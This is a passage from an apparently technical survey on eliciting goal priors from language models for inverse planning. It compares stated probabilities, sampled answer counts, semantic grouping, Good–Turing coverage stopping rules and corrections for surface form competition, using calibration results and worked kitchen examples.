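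Lin and colleagues also found that 50 worked examples in the prompt did nearly as well as the training. They take this to suggest that GPT-3 already had some information about which answers were likely to be wrong. A simpler explanation is that it had learned rough signs of difficulty, such as large numbers. A statistical model they fitted to such signs did only slightly worse than GPT-3 on the questions with several right answers, but clearly worse on multiplication and division.

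A year later, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that preference-tuned chat models could do this with no special training. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat on 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and all 817 from TruthfulQA, which target common misconceptions. In the basic prompt, they asked the model for its best guess, as short as possible, and the probability from 0.0 to 1.0 that the guess was correct. In other versions, they asked for two or four guesses with a probability for each, asked for the probability in a second message, or asked for a step-by-step explanation first.

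The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of three methods. Each cell shows, in order, sampling, one stated guess and four stated guesses.

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 / 0.068 / 0.054 | 0.256 / 0.234 / 0.065 | 0.451 / 0.389 / 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 / 0.041 | 0.219 / 0.201 / 0.056 | 0.445 / 0.350 / 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 / 0.075 | 0.216 / 0.265 / 0.151 | 0.432 / 0.440 / 0.372 |
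| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 / 0.048 | 0.409 / 0.345 / 0.274 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 / 0.071 / 0.069 | 0.266 / 0.196 / 0.105 | 0.405 / 0.386 / 0.231 |

Asking the model to state one guess gave a lower error than sampling in 12 of the 15 comparisons, and asking for four guesses did so in 14. Asking for four guesses instead of one lowered the error for every model on SciQ and TruthfulQA, but not consistently on TriviaQA. Tian and colleagues compare this with a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives before answering. A request for a goal prior already lists the alternatives, so it may have the same benefit.

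The paper calls its baseline the model's conditional probability, but the researchers estimated it by sampling because most of the models did not return log-probabilities. They asked each question ten times and took the share of replies that gave the most common answer, using another model to judge whether two answers meant the same thing. The experiment therefore compares stated numbers with sampling frequency, and does not show that they beat token probabilities read directly. Doubling the number of samples for GPT-3.5 made no meaningful difference. For the Claude models, the researchers kept a default setting that discards the least likely tokens. This makes samples agree more often than the model's full probabilities imply, so it may explain some of the baseline's overconfidence.

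Stated numbers also have less of an advantage on a different measure. Tian and colleagues applied temperature scaling to each method and then computed the squared error that Lin and colleagues used. On TriviaQA, sampling then beat one stated guess for four of the five models, but on TruthfulQA, stated numbers remained better for all five.

With the two-message prompt, having GPT-3.5 write an explanation before its guess lowered the ECE only slightly, from 0.131 to 0.110 on TriviaQA, from 0.340 to 0.323 on SciQ and from 0.431 to 0.419 on TruthfulQA. A model mostly either recalls a trivia answer or doesn't, so there is little to reason about. There is more to reason about when judging what people do in a kitchen at seven in the morning, but these datasets contain no questions like that.

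A trivia question has a fixed answer, so the probability that a guess is correct describes the model's own knowledge. If the question is what a person in a given situation is about to do, the probability that "make tea" is correct equals the share of people in that situation who want tea. Asking for guesses with probabilities therefore gives a prior over goals. However, Tian and colleagues scored only the top guess, and inverse planning also depends on the probabilities of the second, third and fourth guesses.

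### Stated numbers in goal inference

Gelpí and colleagues ask the model for probabilities in LAIP, their system for inverse planning with a language model. In their test, a person looks for lunch among a Chinese, a Mexican and a Japanese restaurant, and has to walk further to see whether the last two are open. They prompt the model for 20 hypotheses about the person's preferences, as mutually exclusive as possible, with a probability for each. The model then estimates how likely each move would be under each hypothesis, and a program applies Bayes' rule.

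LAIP's main result is not evidence that stated priors are good, because the experiment gave each of its 20 hypotheses, written by GPT-4o, the same prior of 0.05. In the experiment, a person walks past the Chinese restaurant, finds the Japanese one closed, and comes back to eat Chinese food. The hypothesis that fits best ranks Japanese food first, Chinese second and Mexican third. LAIP gave it an average of 48.4%, while GPT-4o gave it 1.2% when asked for the posterior directly. An appendix repeats the experiment with priors that the model generated, but it presents the results only as a chart, without numbers or a statistical comparison.

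The choice of prior could have changed the posterior a lot. If we treat the 48.4% as the result of a single run, the person's moves multiplied the odds of the right hypothesis by about 18. If the other hypotheses had kept their relative shares, a stated prior of 0.10 would have raised the posterior to about 66%, and a prior of 0.02 would have lowered it to about 27%.

LAIP does provide evidence about stated likelihoods, since the language model generates those too. Across ten routes, the posteriors computed from GPT-4o's likelihoods had a correlation of 0.94 with those of an ideal Bayesian observer. When GPT-4o stated the posterior directly, the correlation was 0.22. GPT-3.5's likelihoods gave a correlation of 0.62 when a program applied Bayes' rule, and −0.02 when GPT-3.5 did that step itself. The models were better at stating likelihoods than at combining them into a posterior, which favors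 asking the model for a prior and leaving the updating to a program.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Intentions in Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (Xia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses a generated prior in conversation. GPT-4o lists three to five intentions that the other speaker may have, gives each a starting probability, and estimates how well each new remark fits them. The updated probabilities go into the prompt of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which writes the replies. Over 90 scenarios, the smaller model's overall score rose from 3.13 to 3.45, slightly above the 3.38 it scored when given the other speaker's real intentions. This is weak evidence that the probabilities helped, because the smaller model was also using the output of a much stronger one, and there was no test of a version that listed the intentions without numbers. The robot system in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot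 Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* similarly passes a probability for each goal to its planner and its conversation module.

In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) asked models to score the goals without the program, after seeing some of a person's actions. Their prompt contains the rules of a planning problem, the starting state, the candidate goals and the observed actions in order. The model must give every goal a score between 0 and 1, with the scores summing to 1, then list the goals tied for the highest score, and then explain its reasoning.

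The experiments used four standard planning domains. Blocks World involves stacking lettered blocks, Campus is a simple domain with two candidate goals, Driverlog involves delivering packages by truck, and Dock-Worker Robots has long plans with many objects to track. The comparison was an ordinary program that works out which actions each goal requires and counts how many of them the person has already taken. The more goals tie for the top score, the less the scores separate the candidates. Each cell in the table gives the average number of tied goals, first when the recognizer has been given 10% of the actions and then when it has been given all of them.

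| Domain | Candidate goals | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | GPT-OSS-20B | Ordinary program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | 20.3 | 5.3 / 2.0 | 6.4 / 1.5 | 6.6 / 1.4 | 1.3 / 1.4 |
| Campus | 2.0 | 1.9 / 1.1 | 1.5 / 1.0 | 1.4 / 1.1 | 1.1 / 1.0 |
| Driverlog | 7.1 | 2.7 / 1.3 | 2.3 / 1.2 | 2.8 / 1.0 | 1.3 / 1.2 |
| Dock-Worker Robots | 7.3 | 2.3 / 1.9 | 2.2 / 1.0 | 4.0 / 1.0 | 1.2 / 1.0 |

A fourth model, Qwen 3.5-9B, often returned no goals. After 10% of the actions in Blocks World, which is fewer than two moves on average, GPT-5.4 gave an average of 6.4 goals the same top score. The true goal was among them 53% of the time, compared with about 32% if the same number of goals were picked at random. The scores therefore narrowed the list but did not rank the goals left at the top.

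Ties can be correct, because one or two moves often fit many stacks equally well and nothing in everyday life makes one stack of lettered blocks more common than another. A model with no reason to prefer any goal should give them all the same score. However, the models' explanations show that some of the equal scores were mistakes. After someone put down block D, GPT-4o wrote that none of the candidate goals mentioned D, although several did, and scored them all equally. In another case, it wrote that stacking O on R fitted some goals in particular, but still gave every goal the same score. GPT-OSS-20B once gave equal scores because the observed actions seemed to break the rules. They seemed to because some actions were missing from the list, and the prompt had not warned that this might happen.

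The scores alone do not show whether a tie is correct. One remedy is to have the model reason before it scores, which this prompt did not ask for. GPT-OSS-20B probably did so anyway, since it produced between 6,800 and 11,200 tokens per problem on average, compared with about 900 for GPT-4o and 1,200 for GPT-5.4. As the share of actions observed rose from 10% to 100%, the share of problems in which the true goal was among the top-scoring goals rose from 67% to 97% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 47% to 79% for GPT-5.4, but stayed near 44% for GPT-4o. These differences mostly concern how well the models use evidence. An engineer who wants only a prior does not need the model to interpret observed actions, but should still check that the numbers change when the prompt mentions something relevant, such as the time of day.

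### Round numbers and high confidence

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2024) found that the confidence models state is mostly between 80% and 100%, and mostly a multiple of five. This rounding does little harm to the estimates for common goals. If the true shares in the kitchen were 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19, and the model rounded them to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, the posterior for tea after the person fills the kettle would fall from 0.63 to 0.61. People also use round numbers when they do not know the exact value or the listener does not need it, and listeners take such numbers as approximate (*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, 2025).

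Rounding is a problem for rare goals. If someone fills a hot-water bottle on 1% of visits to the kitchen, rounding to the nearest 5% turns that into zero, which rules the goal out permanently. A program should therefore replace any stated zero with a small positive number.

The model's tendency to state high confidence causes larger errors. Competing goals cannot all be above 80%, so in a goal prior this tendency would put too much probability on the most common goal. Suppose the model states 0.90 for tea, 0.06 for coffee and 0.04 for washing up, when the true shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. After the person fills the kettle and reaches for the coffee jar, the program gives coffee a probability of 0.43, instead of the 0.86 it would give using the true shares. Xiong and colleagues and Tian and colleagues both found that asking for several guesses with probabilities reduces calibration error.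 Xiong and colleagues also report that no method was consistently the best and that all of them performed poorly on tasks requiring professional knowledge. Stated numbers may therefore be less reliable for a surgeon's goals than for those of someone making breakfast.

Words such as "likely" are too coarse for a goal prior, because a program that converted them into numbers would have to give every "unlikely" goal the same number. Some engineers may still prefer to ask for words, which avoid a false impression of precision, and current models understand them much as people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models for the number that matched each of 11 expressions, ten times each. The models' average numbers put the expressions in the same order as people's but were somewhat higher, for example about 51% for "possible" compared with people's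 37%. Asking for an explanation made each model's answers more consistent but increased the differences between models.

### Framing and repeated estimates

A stated number can also change with how the prompt presents a fact. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a short description of a scene and a statement about it, and asked how likely the statement was to be true. Jhang then added a sentence that should make the statement more or less likely, introduced either by "Here is something else you learned" or by "Someone said that".

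All 15 model configurations moved their estimates in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points when the sentence was presented as something learned. Presenting it as hearsay reduced the movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points for 13 of the 15. Some reduction is reasonable, because hearsay is weaker evidence. But the hearsay wording also increased the share of cases in which a sentence moved the estimate the wrong way, which is harder to defend. That share rose from 9% to 12% for OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol and from 16% to 22% for OLMo-2-7B, a small open model. An engineer can limit this effect by using the same plain wording for the context in every request.

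The number of estimates requested also matters. In a second comparison, Jhang asked for either one probability or five estimates of it, each with a weight, and took the weighted average of the five. The table shows how often the answers were extreme (at most 5% or at least 95%) and how far they moved in the right direction after new information.

| Model | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five estimates | Movement, one estimate | Movement, five estimates |
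|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 points | 10.7 points |
| OLMo-2-7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 points | 6.3 points |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 points | 22.8 points |

Five estimates made extreme answers rarer, but they also made the two small models much less responsive to the prompt. This matters because a goal prior should change when the prompt mentions that it is early morning or that the person has just eaten. The loss was small for gpt-6.1-sol, and it ranged from zero to 13.7 points across all 15 configurations. The scenes had no known correct probabilities, so the experiment cannot show which answers were more accurate.

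*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), a follow-up that used problems with known answers, found that asking for weights along with several estimates raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points on problems that require Bayes' rule. Weighting the same estimates instead of taking a plain average changed the error by less than 0.1 points, so the increase came from asking for the weights. Reasoning had helped little on trivia, but on these problems, having the model work through the arithmetic in a few short steps brought the error close to its minimum.

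These results need not contradict those of Tian and colleagues, who found that asking for more guesses helped. Their models named different possible answers, while Jhang's gave repeated estimates of the same probability. A goal prior requires different answers, with a probability for each goal. The closest test to this in Jhang's follow-up had three options that covered every possibility. Asking for all three probabilities in one reply and rescaling them reduced the error in the probabilities, but did not reliably make the model's choice of option more accurate.

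## The case for sampling many answers and counting them

A program can ask a language model many times what a person in a given situation wants to do, and use the share of answers that name each goal as the prior. Sampled answers can include goals the engineer never thought of, such as descaling the kettle, whereas sequence scoring and lettered options need a list of goals in advance. Sampling also works through any interface that returns text, doesn't depend on how well the model writes percentages, and lets the program count "make tea" and "brew a cup of tea" as one goal.

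The prompt should ask what one imagined person might want, for example, "Someone walks into this kitchen. Name one thing they might be there to do." If it asked for the model's best guess, nearly every sample would give the same answer, such as making tea.

### Drawing, grouping and counting

The program sends the same prompt *n* times, puts answers with the same meaning into one group, and divides the size of each group by *n*. Suppose 50 answers contain "make tea" 14 times, "brew a cup of tea" 11 times, "make coffee" 15 times and "wash up" 10 times. The prior is then 0.5 for tea, 0.3 for coffee and 0.2 for washing up. Each share estimates the total probability of every wording *s* of a goal *g* in the context *c*:

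$$P(g \mid c) = \sum_{s \in g} P(s \mid c)$$

Sequence scoring would need a list of all those wordings to compute the sum. Sampling estimates it without one.

The best-known way of grouping answers comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They wanted to catch wrong answers that change arbitrarily each time a model is asked. They drew ten answers to each question and grouped two answers together if each implied the other, given the question. GPT-3.5 judged whether one answer implied another. Their program compared each new answer with the first member of each existing group and started a new group if none matched.

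They then calculated the semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings:

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_{g} P(g \mid c)\,\ln P(g \mid c)$$

The entropy is zero when every answer means the same thing, and it is 1.03 for the kitchen shares. If the program counted the two wordings of tea separately, the entropy would rise to 1.37, though the person would be no harder to predict. A goal prior needs only the shares, so the program can skip the entropy calculation.

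Across 30 combinations of task and model, a randomly chosen correct answer had a lower semantic entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one 79% of the time. The figure was 69% for an entropy that ignored meaning. Computing semantic entropy only by counting answers worked about as well as also using token probabilities. Grouping by meaning therefore recovers useful information, but this test only measured how well the method ranked questions by uncertainty, so the shares assigned to each meaning could still have been wrong.

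In over 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, 2025) drew 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the share of the largest group with how often it was right. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, including models with under a billion parameters, but many fine-tuned models were overconfident. The researchers argue that predicting text rewards this calibration, provided the model can tell before it starts writing which meanings it is likely to produce. This is the best evidence that sampled shares can be meaningful probabilities, but it covers only the largest group, on questions with one right answer.

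### Errors in grouping

Grouping can split one goal into several. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when a television service launched. Some answers gave the year and others the full date, so the method separated them and treated the model as uncertain. The same problem arises when goals differ in their level of detail. Making green tea implies making tea, but not the reverse, so the two-way test separates them and the prior contains overlapping goals.

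Splitting one goal between two descriptions does limited damage in inverse planning. If half of tea's 0.5 probability goes to a second description, and the planner gives both descriptions the same likelihoods, their posteriors still add up to the right total. The split causes trouble if an assistant acts on the single most probable goal. After the person fills the kettle, the two tea goals and coffee would tie at 0.31 each, so the assistant might choose coffee even though tea is twice as likely.

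Wrongly merging two goals is worse, because later observations cannot undo it. If the program merges tea and coffee into "make a hot drink", that goal gets a probability of 0.8, and the program still can't determine which drink to help with after the person reaches for the coffee jar.

*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), which introduced semantic entropy, acknowledges that the result can also depend on the order of the answers. Suppose the judge accepts "make a brew" as equivalent to both "make tea" and "make coffee". If "make a brew" comes first, the other two match it and all three merge. If "make tea" comes first, "make a brew" joins it, but "make coffee" stays separate because it doesn't match "make tea".

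Both kinds of error are common enough to matter. In *Answer Consolidation* (2022), a model wrongly separated 318 of 2,614 pairs of answers, or 12.2%. In most of the unambiguous cases the researchers examined, the two answers had the same meaning in different words. In an audit of 200 merged pairs in *Anchor and Check* (2026), 8% were clearly wrong. Neither study grouped goals, so an engineer should read a sample of the groups before trusting the counts.

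### How many samples are enough

Even with perfect grouping, the shares vary by chance. The standard error, which is the typical size of that variation, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

for a goal with true share *p*. With 50 samples and a share of 0.2, it is 0.057, so estimates between about 0.09 and 0.31 are unremarkable. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

| Samples | Standard error for a goal at 0.2 | Chance of never seeing a 1% goal |
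|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.126 | 90% |
| 50 | 0.057 | 61% |
| 200 | 0.028 | 13% |
| 299 | 0.023 | 5% |

Ten samples, the number Farquhar and colleagues used, are too few for a goal prior. With the kitchen shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, coffee would tie or beat tea in about 29% of sets of ten. In sets of 50, this falls to about 6%.

Rare goals need far more samples. The chance that *n* samples all miss a 1% goal is 0.99 to the power *n*, which first drops below 5% at 299 samples. 50 samples would probably not include "fill a hot-water bottle", so the program would give it zero probability, which Bayes' rule can never raise. Small samples also make the whole distribution look too narrow. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found that ten samples understate semantic entropy on average. They calculate that ten samples should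 be expected to miss at least one meaning once there are more than four, if the second most common meaning is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on.

### Settings that remove rare goals

The sampling settings can change the prior, apart from any random sampling error. Providers let users set the temperature, and many also offer truncation, which discards unlikely tokens before each draw. A common form, called top-p, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. The table shows the effect of these settings when a single token determines the goal and the hot-water bottle has a true share of 0.01.

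| Goal | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make tea | 0.665 | 0.50 | 0.395 | 0.505 |
| Make coffee | 0.239 | 0.30 | 0.306 | 0.303 |
| Wash up | 0.096 | 0.19 | 0.243 | 0.192 |
| Fill a hot-water bottle | 0.0003 | 0.01 | 0.056 | 0 |

At temperature 0.5, it would take about 11,000 samples to have a 95% chance of getting the hot-water bottle once. With top-p at 0.9, it would never appear. Truncation barely changes the estimated probabilities of the common goals, so an engineer who looks only at those would not notice that the hot-water bottle is missing.

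Temperature can also reverse the order of two goals, because it acts on tokens rather than meanings. Suppose tea's 0.5 is split evenly among five wordings that start with different words, while coffee's 0.3 belongs to one wording. At temperature 0.5, the program squares each probability before rescaling. Tea's total becomes 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 and coffee's becomes 0.09, so coffee comes up nearly twice as often.

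Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 but used top-p at 0.9 and kept only the 50 most likely tokens. They report that their method was not very sensitive to such details, which is plausible for detecting unreliable answers. For a goal prior, though, the program should sample at temperature 1 without truncation.

### A robot arm that counts proposals

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu et al., 2026) uses counts as a goal prior in a working system. A person steers a robot arm with a joystick, and the robot tries to work out the task and help with it. Earlier systems of this kind usually chose from a fixed list of goals. In this one, a language model proposes the goals, and the system revises them as the person works. The paper describes the system as a particle filter, a method that keeps a set of weighted guesses, reweights them as evidence arrives and adds new ones.

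The program describes the scene to the language model in words, along with the goals that the person has already completed or rejected. Many parallel requests then each return a proposed goal in a fixed format, an action followed by an object, such as Open(Oven). A language model puts proposals with the same action and object into one group, even if their wording differs slightly. The program goes through the proposals one at a time and estimates after each one how much of the model's distribution it has covered:

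$$\hat{C} = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of proposals so far and *f*₁ is the number of groups with exactly one proposal. When the estimate reaches 0.95, the program stops, drops the goals proposed only once, and gives each remaining goal a starting weight equal to its share of the remaining proposals.

Suppose the first proposal is to fill a hot-water bottle, and it never comes up again. After 20 proposals, the program has counted 11 for tea, 6 for coffee and 2 for washing up. The coverage is now 1 − 1/20 = 0.95, so the program stops and removes the hot-water bottle. The starting weights for the other three goals are 0.58, 0.32 and 0.11. A goal with a true share of 1% would have less than a 2% chance of being kept after a round of 20 proposals, since it would have to come up at least twice.

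The program then updates the weights as the person moves the joystick. It works out how the arm would move under each goal and raises the weight of goals whose movement points the same way as the person's. It caps every weight at 0.95. Once a goal's weight passes 0.8, the robot's motion makes up 10% of the combined movement and the person's makes up 90%. If the person's movement points away from every goal, the robot stops helping, and the language model takes this into account in its next round of proposals. A dropped goal can therefore return, so a weight of zero is less damaging here than in a system with a fixed list of goals.

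Twelve people tried the system on tabletop tasks in three scenes. They also used the joystick alone and two rival systems: SAPS, which was told the goal aloud, and CASPER, which guesses the goal with a vision-language model and then carries out the task by itself. In the two scenes for which the robots had prepared skills or training, the new system succeeded more often and finished sooner than either rival, and it inferred goals more accurately than CASPER. In the third scene, where it had to learn the skills, it reached 100% success by the third attempt, compared with about 67% for SAPS. Its success rate and completion time were similar to the joystick's alone, but people spent less time steering. Eleven of the 12 people preferred it.

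These results are for the whole system. CASPER also differs from the new system in how it commits to a goal, shares control and learns new skills, and no version of the new system started with equal weights or stated probabilities. The study therefore shows that a prior built from counts can work in a useful robot, but not how much the counts contributed.

### When two matching proposals look like full coverage

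The coverage formula is the Good–Turing estimator, which *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (Skorski, 2021) traces to Good and Turing's codebreaking in the Second World War. It estimates the missing mass, the total probability of everything that has not yet appeared, as *f*₁/*n*. An answer is the only one of its kind exactly when none of the other *n* − 1 answers named the same goal. The share of such answers, *f*₁/*n*, therefore estimates how often a fresh answer would be new after *n* − 1 draws. *Forking* (2026) gives the exact version, in which the two quantities are equal on average.

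An estimate from a single small sample can still be badly wrong. If the first two proposals are both "make tea", no goal has exactly one proposal, so the estimated coverage is 1. The true coverage is 0.5, because coffee and washing up have not appeared. With the kitchen shares, the first two proposals match 38% of the time, which gives an estimated missing mass of zero, and differ 62% of the time, which gives an estimate of one. These estimates average 0.62, which is exactly the expected missing mass after one draw, but neither estimate is useful.

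The rule in Fu and colleagues' system is especially vulnerable to this because the program checks the estimate after every proposal and stops the first time it is high enough. Under the formula as written, if the first two proposals match, the program stops and gives that goal all the weight. Even after the cap, the goal's weight is above the 0.8 needed for the robot to start helping. With fewer than 20 proposals, the program can stop only when every goal seen so far has come up at least twice. With the kitchen shares, it would stop within four proposals 52% of the time, and none of those early stops would have all three goals on the list.

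Requiring at least, say, 50 proposals before the first check would remove most of the problem. Better formulas help less. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) describes an automatic search for alternatives to the Good–Turing estimator, which found some with about 80% of its mean squared error. McCabe and colleagues combine Good–Turing with a measure of how similar the answers are, because when every answer is different, counts alone give very little information and the usual estimate of the number of meanings breaks down.

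### One sample for each chain of reasoning

Each sample from a reasoning model needs its own chain of reasoning, because 50 answers drawn after the same chain mostly repeat that chain's conclusion.

Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, tracked how the distribution over final answers changes during reasoning, using 16 models and four sets of reasoning problems. They stopped a chain of reasoning at various points, sampled many continuations from each point, and counted the final answers. In one example, 12 was the most likely answer at first, but 18 overtook it as the reasoning went on. For a prior over human goals, we need the distribution at the start, before any particular reasoning has shifted it.

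Suppose again that half of all chains give tea a final probability of 0.99 and the other half give it 0.01. Fifty answers from 50 separate chains have a standard error of 0.07. Fifty answers from only five chains, ten from each, have a standard error of 0.22, because answers from the same chain are nearly always the same, so the program effectively has only five samples. Averaging token probabilities over the chains, as *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) does in a related method, hardly helps here, since nearly all the variation is between chains.

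Switching reasoning off takes less compute, but it estimates a different probability. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) distinguishes the probability of an answer averaged over all reasoning chains from its probability when the model answers at once. Sampling whole chains can take many tokens. GPT-OSS-20B needed 6,800 tokens per problem even in its shortest set of Gusmão and colleagues' tests, and at that length 50 runs would take 340,000 tokens for one prior.

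Sampling whole chains was already a standard way to improve accuracy. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) samples many chains and keeps only the most common answer. A goal prior keeps all the counts, which are harder to trust than the most common answer. When Nakkiran and colleagues had base models reason through school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was often much lower than that accuracy. Some of the disagreement between chains came from slips in the reasoning. With goals, we could not tell from the counts which disagreements came from such slips and which came from real differences between people.

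### Several answers in one reply

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) combine sampling with stated probabilities in *Verbalized Sampling*. They prompt the model to sample several responses, usually five, at random from the full distribution and give them in one reply, each with a probability. The program can repeat the request to collect more. They designed this method for fine-tuned models, which tend to repeat a few typical answers when asked for one at a time. In creative writing, the method made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse.

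Two other experiments by Zhang and colleagues are closer to a goal prior. In one, models simulated 600 rolls of a fair die, and the researchers compared the results with equal shares for each face. In the other, models gave 100 answers to each of 40 questions with at least 20 right answers, such as naming a US state, and the researchers compared the frequency of each answer with its frequency in a large collection of web text. They measured both gaps by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and has no upper limit.

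| Request | Divergence, die rolls | Divergence, open questions | Share of right answers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 0.926 | 14.43 | 10% |
| A list without probabilities | 0.058 | 4.27 | 64% |
| A list with probabilities | 0.027 | 3.50 | 67% |

The result in the first row is a serious problem for plain sampling. A hundred separate requests produced only a tenth of the right answers, so more samples from these models would mostly have repeated the same few answers.

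Most of the improvement came from asking for a list. Also asking for probabilities made a smaller difference, and *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent gain from them. In that study, lists of up to 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers without probabilities and 87% with them. For the small model Llama 8B, coverage was 92% without probabilities and 94% with them.

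Counting answers from lists also distorts the result. If each reply names five different goals, no goal, including tea, can have a share above 0.2. A goal prior should therefore use the stated probabilities and average them over several replies. When Zhang and colleagues tried this with US states, Claude 4 Sonnet's probabilities, averaged over ten replies, had a divergence of only 0.12 from the states' frequencies in web text. As Jhang notes, the target there is how often an answer occurs, which is the right kind of quantity for a goal prior. But frequencies in text need not match frequencies in life.

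One experiment by Zhang and colleagues did use human behavior. Models played people being asked to donate to a children's charity, and their donations were compared with those in 200 real conversations. The measure was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1. Ordinary prompting scored 0.39 on average, lists without probabilities 0.29, and two versions of verbalized sampling 0.20 and 0.25. The version that scored 0.20 picked at random from the model's suggestions and ignored their probabilities. The average error for individual conversations fell only from 0.65 to 0.63, so the models matched the overall distribution of donations better but were hardly any better at predicting how much each person would give.

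Verbalized sampling may be most useful for finding rare goals. A variant of the prompt asks only for responses with probabilities below 0.10, which might bring up the hot-water bottle in a single reply instead of 299. The program would still need a reliable probability for that goal.

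## Whether different wordings of one goal split its probability

A language model divides a total probability of one among all the texts that could come next, so different wordings of the same goal compete for probability. The more "brew a cup of tea" gets, the less is left for "make tea", even though the person wants the same thing. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this effect, using "surface form" to mean one particular wording. The paper describes asking GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gives "U.S. of A." a lower one, because few people write the name that way.

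Sequence scoring normally uses one wording per goal and loses the probability of all the others.

### One wording per goal

Suppose a model splits its probability for tea among "make tea" (0.20), "brew a cup of tea" (0.15) and "get a cup of tea" (0.15). It puts nearly all of its probability for coffee on "make coffee", and its probability for washing up is less spread out than tea's but more than coffee's. The program scores only the first wording of each goal, then rescales those scores to sum to 1.

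| Goal | Total over all wordings | Scored wording | Share of the total | Prior after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make tea | 0.50 | 0.20 | 40% | 0.33 |
| Make coffee | 0.30 | 0.28 | 93% | 0.47 |
| Wash up | 0.20 | 0.12 | 60% | 0.20 |

Once the person fills the kettle, coffee overtakes tea. The program gives coffee a probability of 0.49 and tea 0.42, when it should give coffee 0.31 and tea 0.61.

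The error arises because the scored wordings have different shares of their goals' probability, as the fourth column shows. If every scored wording had 60% of its goal's probability, rescaling would cancel the loss and the prior would be right, as it is here for washing up. Goals that people describe in many ways lose probability to goals with one standard name.

*Apples to Apples?* (2026) argues that paraphrases usually carry slightly different information, so there is no theoretical reason to expect a model to give them similar probabilities. For instance, "brew a cup of tea" suggests one cup, while "make tea" could mean a pot. Different probabilities for the two phrases are therefore not an error in the model, but it is a mistake to treat the probability of either phrase as the probability of the goal.

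### Dividing by the wording's usual probability

Holtzman and colleagues' remedy is domain-conditional pointwise mutual information. It compares the probability of a wording *w* in the full context *c* with its probability after a short, general phrase *d* that only indicates what kind of answer should follow:

$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w \mid d)}$$

Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of this ratio, and it ranks the options in the same order. If *c* is "The bar closed because", *d* is just "because". An unusual wording has a low probability after both *c* and *d*, so its rarity cancels out.

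With the largest GPT-3 model, this score was the best or tied for best on 10 of 16 sets of test questions. Compared with plain sequence scoring, it raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA (school science), from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA and from 85.2% to 89.2% on COPA (causes and effects). It lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5% on HellaSwag (choosing the best continuation of a passage) and from 73.5% to 63.3% on ARC Easy (also science).

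These gains do not prove that competition between wordings was the problem. Holtzman and colleagues tested this by reversing the COPA questions, so that the model read each option first and then scored the same fixed sentence. This removed any competition between wordings. For example, "it was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30AM" originally had log-probabilities of about −16 and −20 as reasons for a bar closing, which makes the first about 55 times as probable. After the reversal, the bar closing had a log-probability of about −12 given either reason. Across the whole test, however, the reversal changed the accuracy of plain scoring by only −1.6 to +1.0 percentage points for the four GPT-3 models. The reversed questions sound less natural, which may have hidden a benefit.

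The score has a more basic problem as a goal prior. Suppose *d* is "She went into the kitchen to", and *c* adds that it is seven in the morning, when coffee is more popular. Each scored wording has the same share of its goal's probability under *c* as under *d*.

| Goal | Probability in general | Probability at seven | Scored wording, general | Scored wording, at seven | Ratio | Ratio rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
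| Make tea | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.160 | 0.8 | 0.27 |
| Make coffee | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.448 | 1.6 | 0.53 |
| Wash up | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.072 | 0.6 | 0.20 |

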